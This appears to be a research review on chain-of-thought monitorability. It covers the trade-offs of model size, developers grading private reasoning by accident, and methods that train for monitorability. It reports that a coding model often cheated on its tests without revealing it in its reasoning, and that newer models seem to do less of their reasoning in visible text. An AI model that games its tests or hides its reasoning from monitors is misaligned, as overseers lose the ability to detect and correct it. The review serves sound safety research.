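To see how size affects monitorability, OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about 100, then trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same tasks. A small model that reasoned at length could roughly match the performance of a large model that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. Choosing the small model means using more computation per answer and accepting slightly lower performance, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. The size of this tax is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once and one fell well off the trend.

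### Private reasoning and proofs written for a reader

Step rewards directly shape a model's reasoning trace, and many safety researchers now think developers shouldn't do this when the reasoning is private. OpenAI explains that when someone asks a chat model to think step by step, the steps are part of its reply and have to meet the same standards as the rest. A reasoning model thinks in a separate space, and training doesn't penalize what it writes there. Training still favors thinking that leads to good answers, so the trace should contain information about how the model reached its answer.

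Grading a model's private reasoning can make it a less reliable record of how the model reached its answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues warned that the ability to monitor this reasoning may be fragile and recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect it. In 2026, Korbak, Carroll and Baker restated OpenAI's commitment not to apply optimization pressure directly to the reasoning of its frontier models.

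This commitment fits poorly with the company's 2023 argument, which counted direct rewards for human-approved reasoning as a safety advantage. The two positions concern different properties of reasoning. Reasoning that people approve of may be sound and easy to read, but monitoring requires reasoning that reveals what the model will do, including things nobody would approve of. A step reward could make reasoning sounder and easier to read but less revealing, and this would count as a negative tax in a study that measured only soundness.

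A proof is different because the user asked for it and relies on it, so grading its steps means grading the product. Most of DeepSeekMath-V2's reward came from the quality of its finished proofs. A developer can reward every line of a proof without grading the thinking that led to it. Many of the step-reward experiments don't separate the two, because the model writes one solution that serves as both its working and its answer.

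Separating them doesn't fully protect the private part. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* notes that reinforcement learning on outputs has also changed models' private reasoning. Redwood, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, thinks this spillover could easily matter more than a small amount of accidental grading.

### Reasoning that developers graded by accident

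OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that it had broken its own rule against training on private reasoning. It had built a system to detect such training and found that, in some past runs, the language models that graded answers could also read the reasoning. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts. According to Redwood Research, which reviewed an early draft, OpenAI concluded that the mistake probably had no substantial effect on monitorability.

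OpenAI had several reasons for this conclusion. Letting graders see the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the rewards they gave. Monitorability scores stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. The company also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, but not GPT-5.4 Thinking, and got the same monitorability score. In separate experiments, it deliberately graded reasoning and checked several properties of the reasoning, none of which changed at these amounts of training. All but one of these experiments had more affected samples than any of the released models.

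Redwood Research mostly agreed. Its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the concern he would otherwise have had about deploying these models. The remaining concern is effects too small or too rare for the tests to detect. Graders that saw the reasoning agreed with graders that didn't about as often as graders with slightly different instructions agreed with each other, so the comparison could miss a difference of around 1%. At the scale of OpenAI's training, a weak influence might still add up.

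The reviewer thought there was perhaps a 3% chance that the grading had led models to leave out worrying goals they would otherwise have mentioned. Even then, he expected their reasoning to reveal most harmful actions. The main harm would be that researchers might miss evidence that a model is misaligned. He added that the case depends partly on trusting OpenAI, which didn't share all of its evidence, and wouldn't convince a reader who assumed OpenAI had reported its evidence selectively.

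Anthropic made a similar mistake on a larger scale. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that the company exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the reward in about 8% of training episodes. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error affected fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's episodes, mostly near the end of training.

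Redwood Research estimated that checking 100 random grader inputs would probably have caught the larger error, if the checker knew what to look for. If 8% of inputs contain private reasoning, 100 random checks will miss all of them only about once in 4,000 tries. For the smaller error, 100 checks would find an example less than 1% of the time, so a developer needs an automatic scan like OpenAI's. Redwood thought a process reliable enough to protect Mythos would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build, which is a small alignment tax for a frontier developer.

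The same post praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of training. OpenAI's later disclosure shows that this is hard to judge from outside the company, and even from inside it without a scan.

### Monitorability under outcome training

Outcome training changes private reasoning even when developers leave it ungraded. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, tested earlier reports that monitorability improves by itself early in such training. They trained two small models, with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, on mathematics, code, science, instruction following or mixtures of these, and rewarded only correctness and format. In the main tests, they added hints to the prompts and used a 32-billion-parameter monitor to judge from the trace whether the hint had influenced the answer.

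The table gives the average change in g-mean² for the two models on tests of science, code and general knowledge. The last column shows the change from the best score in the first 300 updates.

| Training data | Gain in updates 0–300 | Further gain in updates 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
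| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Most of the improvement came early, and its size depended heavily on the training data. Training the 4-billion-parameter model on science made its reasoning slightly less monitorable on science problems and much less monitorable on code. Adding a stage of instruction-following data after the other three kinds raised the smaller model's peak score from 0.420 to 0.566 and the larger model's from 0.542 to 0.639. These runs lasted 1,200 updates instead of 800, so some of the gain could come from longer training.

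Performance rose in most runs, but its correlation with monitorability was weak and changed sign between models and subjects. The smaller model lost substantial performance when trained only on instruction following. Xiong and colleagues call the resulting model highly monitorable, which would make the loss a positive tax. But its peak monitorability score, 0.388, was the lowest of the four training plans they compared for the smaller model. Training on all four kinds of data reached 0.500, and performance generally improved in runs that included other subjects. A developer could probably have avoided this tax by choosing better data.

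They found a milder trade-off when they raised the maximum length of the smaller model's solutions in training from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens. Average monitorability fell from 0.36 to 0.29, and performance improved slightly. Training on hard problems, which the model rarely solved, led to lower average monitorability than training on easy ones (0.21 versus 0.39) and much worse performance.

The scores need caution because the hints are in the prompt, so a model could score well by attending closely to the prompt even if its written reasoning had little influence on the answer. In checkpoints with higher scores, the model usually attended more to the prompt, and it attended less to its reasoning when answering. Xiong and colleagues therefore also changed the end of the reasoning and checked whether the answer changed accordingly. The two measures mostly agreed for the 4-billion-parameter model.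 For the smaller model, they agreed in mathematics but less consistently on general questions.

### Training for monitorability directly

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, rewarded reasoning for being informative about the output. For each prompt, the model writes $n$ traces, each followed by an output, and $p_{ik}$ is the probability of output $i$ after trace $k$. The reward for a trace compares how likely its output is after that trace with how likely it is on average after all the traces:

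$$r_i=\frac{1}{L_i}\,\log\frac{p_{ii}}{(p_{i1}+\dots+p_{in})/n}$$

Here $L_i$ is the length of output $i$. Suppose there are two traces, and an output has probability 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2 after the other. The average is 0.5, so the reward before dividing by $L_i$ is $\log(0.8/0.5)$, or 0.47. If the output is equally likely after both traces, the reward is zero, because the trace doesn't help predict the output.

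The method concentrates on the least informative traces, so the model can't increase its reward by improving traces that are already clear. A separate constraint discourages the model from changing which outputs follow a given trace, and so from giving old wording a new meaning. The training uses no human labels, answer key or monitor verdicts.

The main accuracy results are for GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters. The researchers first trained a version of the model to write shorter reasoning, which made it harder to monitor. They then applied their method to both this version and the original. The table uses the looser of two constraint settings. GPQA-Diamond contains science questions, MMLU-Pro covers 14 subjects, and the AIME set combines the 2024 and 2025 competitions.

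| Model | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.4% | 78.6% | 77.9% |
| Original, then monitorability training | 49.6% | 79.0% | 80.8% |
| Shortened | 44.3% | 75.5% | 58.8% |
| Shortened, then monitorability training | 46.6% | 76.7% | 64.2% |

The original model's accuracy barely changed, apart from a three-point rise on the 60 AIME problems that could be chance. The shortened model improved on all three tests. On GPQA-Diamond, it also recovered 56% of its lost monitorability, as judged by another language model, and kept 80% of its reduction in length.

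The improvement over the shortened model isn't a negative tax on accuracy, because the original model was still more accurate. The paper's most dramatic result isn't a negative tax either, because the researchers deliberately produced a bad model to start from, and no developer would choose it as the best alternative. That coding model often cheated on its tests and rarely showed it in its reasoning. Monitorability training raised the share of correct programs it wrote from 11.2% to 48.6%, and a monitor caught 37.4% of the remaining cheating, compared with 1.4% before the training.

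Removing the constraint lowered the shortened model's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond from 46.6% to 27.4% and made its reasoning almost four times as long.

Even with the constraint, the trained model can use more computation. The original model's average trace on GPQA-Diamond grew from about 71 sentences to 115, so a comparison at equal computation would have to give the untrained model the same increase. In other tests the reasoning got shorter. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, a 7-billion-parameter model's traces shrank by about a tenth. A monitor reading part of a trace also predicted more accurately whether the response would be safe. Its accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe responses, rose from 63.8% to 74.6%. The share of unsafe responses fell from 25.7% to 19.0%.

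This method puts optimization pressure on private reasoning, so a strict rule against such pressure would forbid it. Anwar and colleagues kept monitors' judgments out of the reward so that the model would have no particular monitor to learn to evade. They say researchers still need to find out whether the gains survive further training. For now, the results are fairly good evidence that a developer can improve monitorability with little or no loss of accuracy, but not that monitorability improves accuracy.

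### Whether monitorability lasts as models grow

Evidence from 2025 on how scale affects monitorability was mildly reassuring. OpenAI tracked monitorability over two of its frontier reinforcement learning runs and found that it rose at first and then changed little, but warned that much larger runs might still reduce it.

OpenAI's later work is more pessimistic. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines how well models perform without written reasoning and how well they can control what they write when they do reason in writing. Better pretraining and some architecture changes improved performance without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase models' control over their written reasoning. OpenAI acknowledges that these two abilities are imperfect proxies for monitorability but expects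 models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

People outside the company have seen signs of this in released models. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that safety researchers think OpenAI's Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. The UK's AI Security Institute reached a similar conclusion in December 2026 from its pre-release tests of models. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

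A reward that makes a small model's reasoning more informative may therefore do less for a larger model that can solve the same problem without writing much down. Step rewards may also do less, since a grader can only score steps that the model writes. To show that a negative tax persists in larger models, researchers would have to repeat the equal-cost comparison at several model sizes, measure both monitorability and accuracy, and include tasks that the largest model can't solve without written reasoning.
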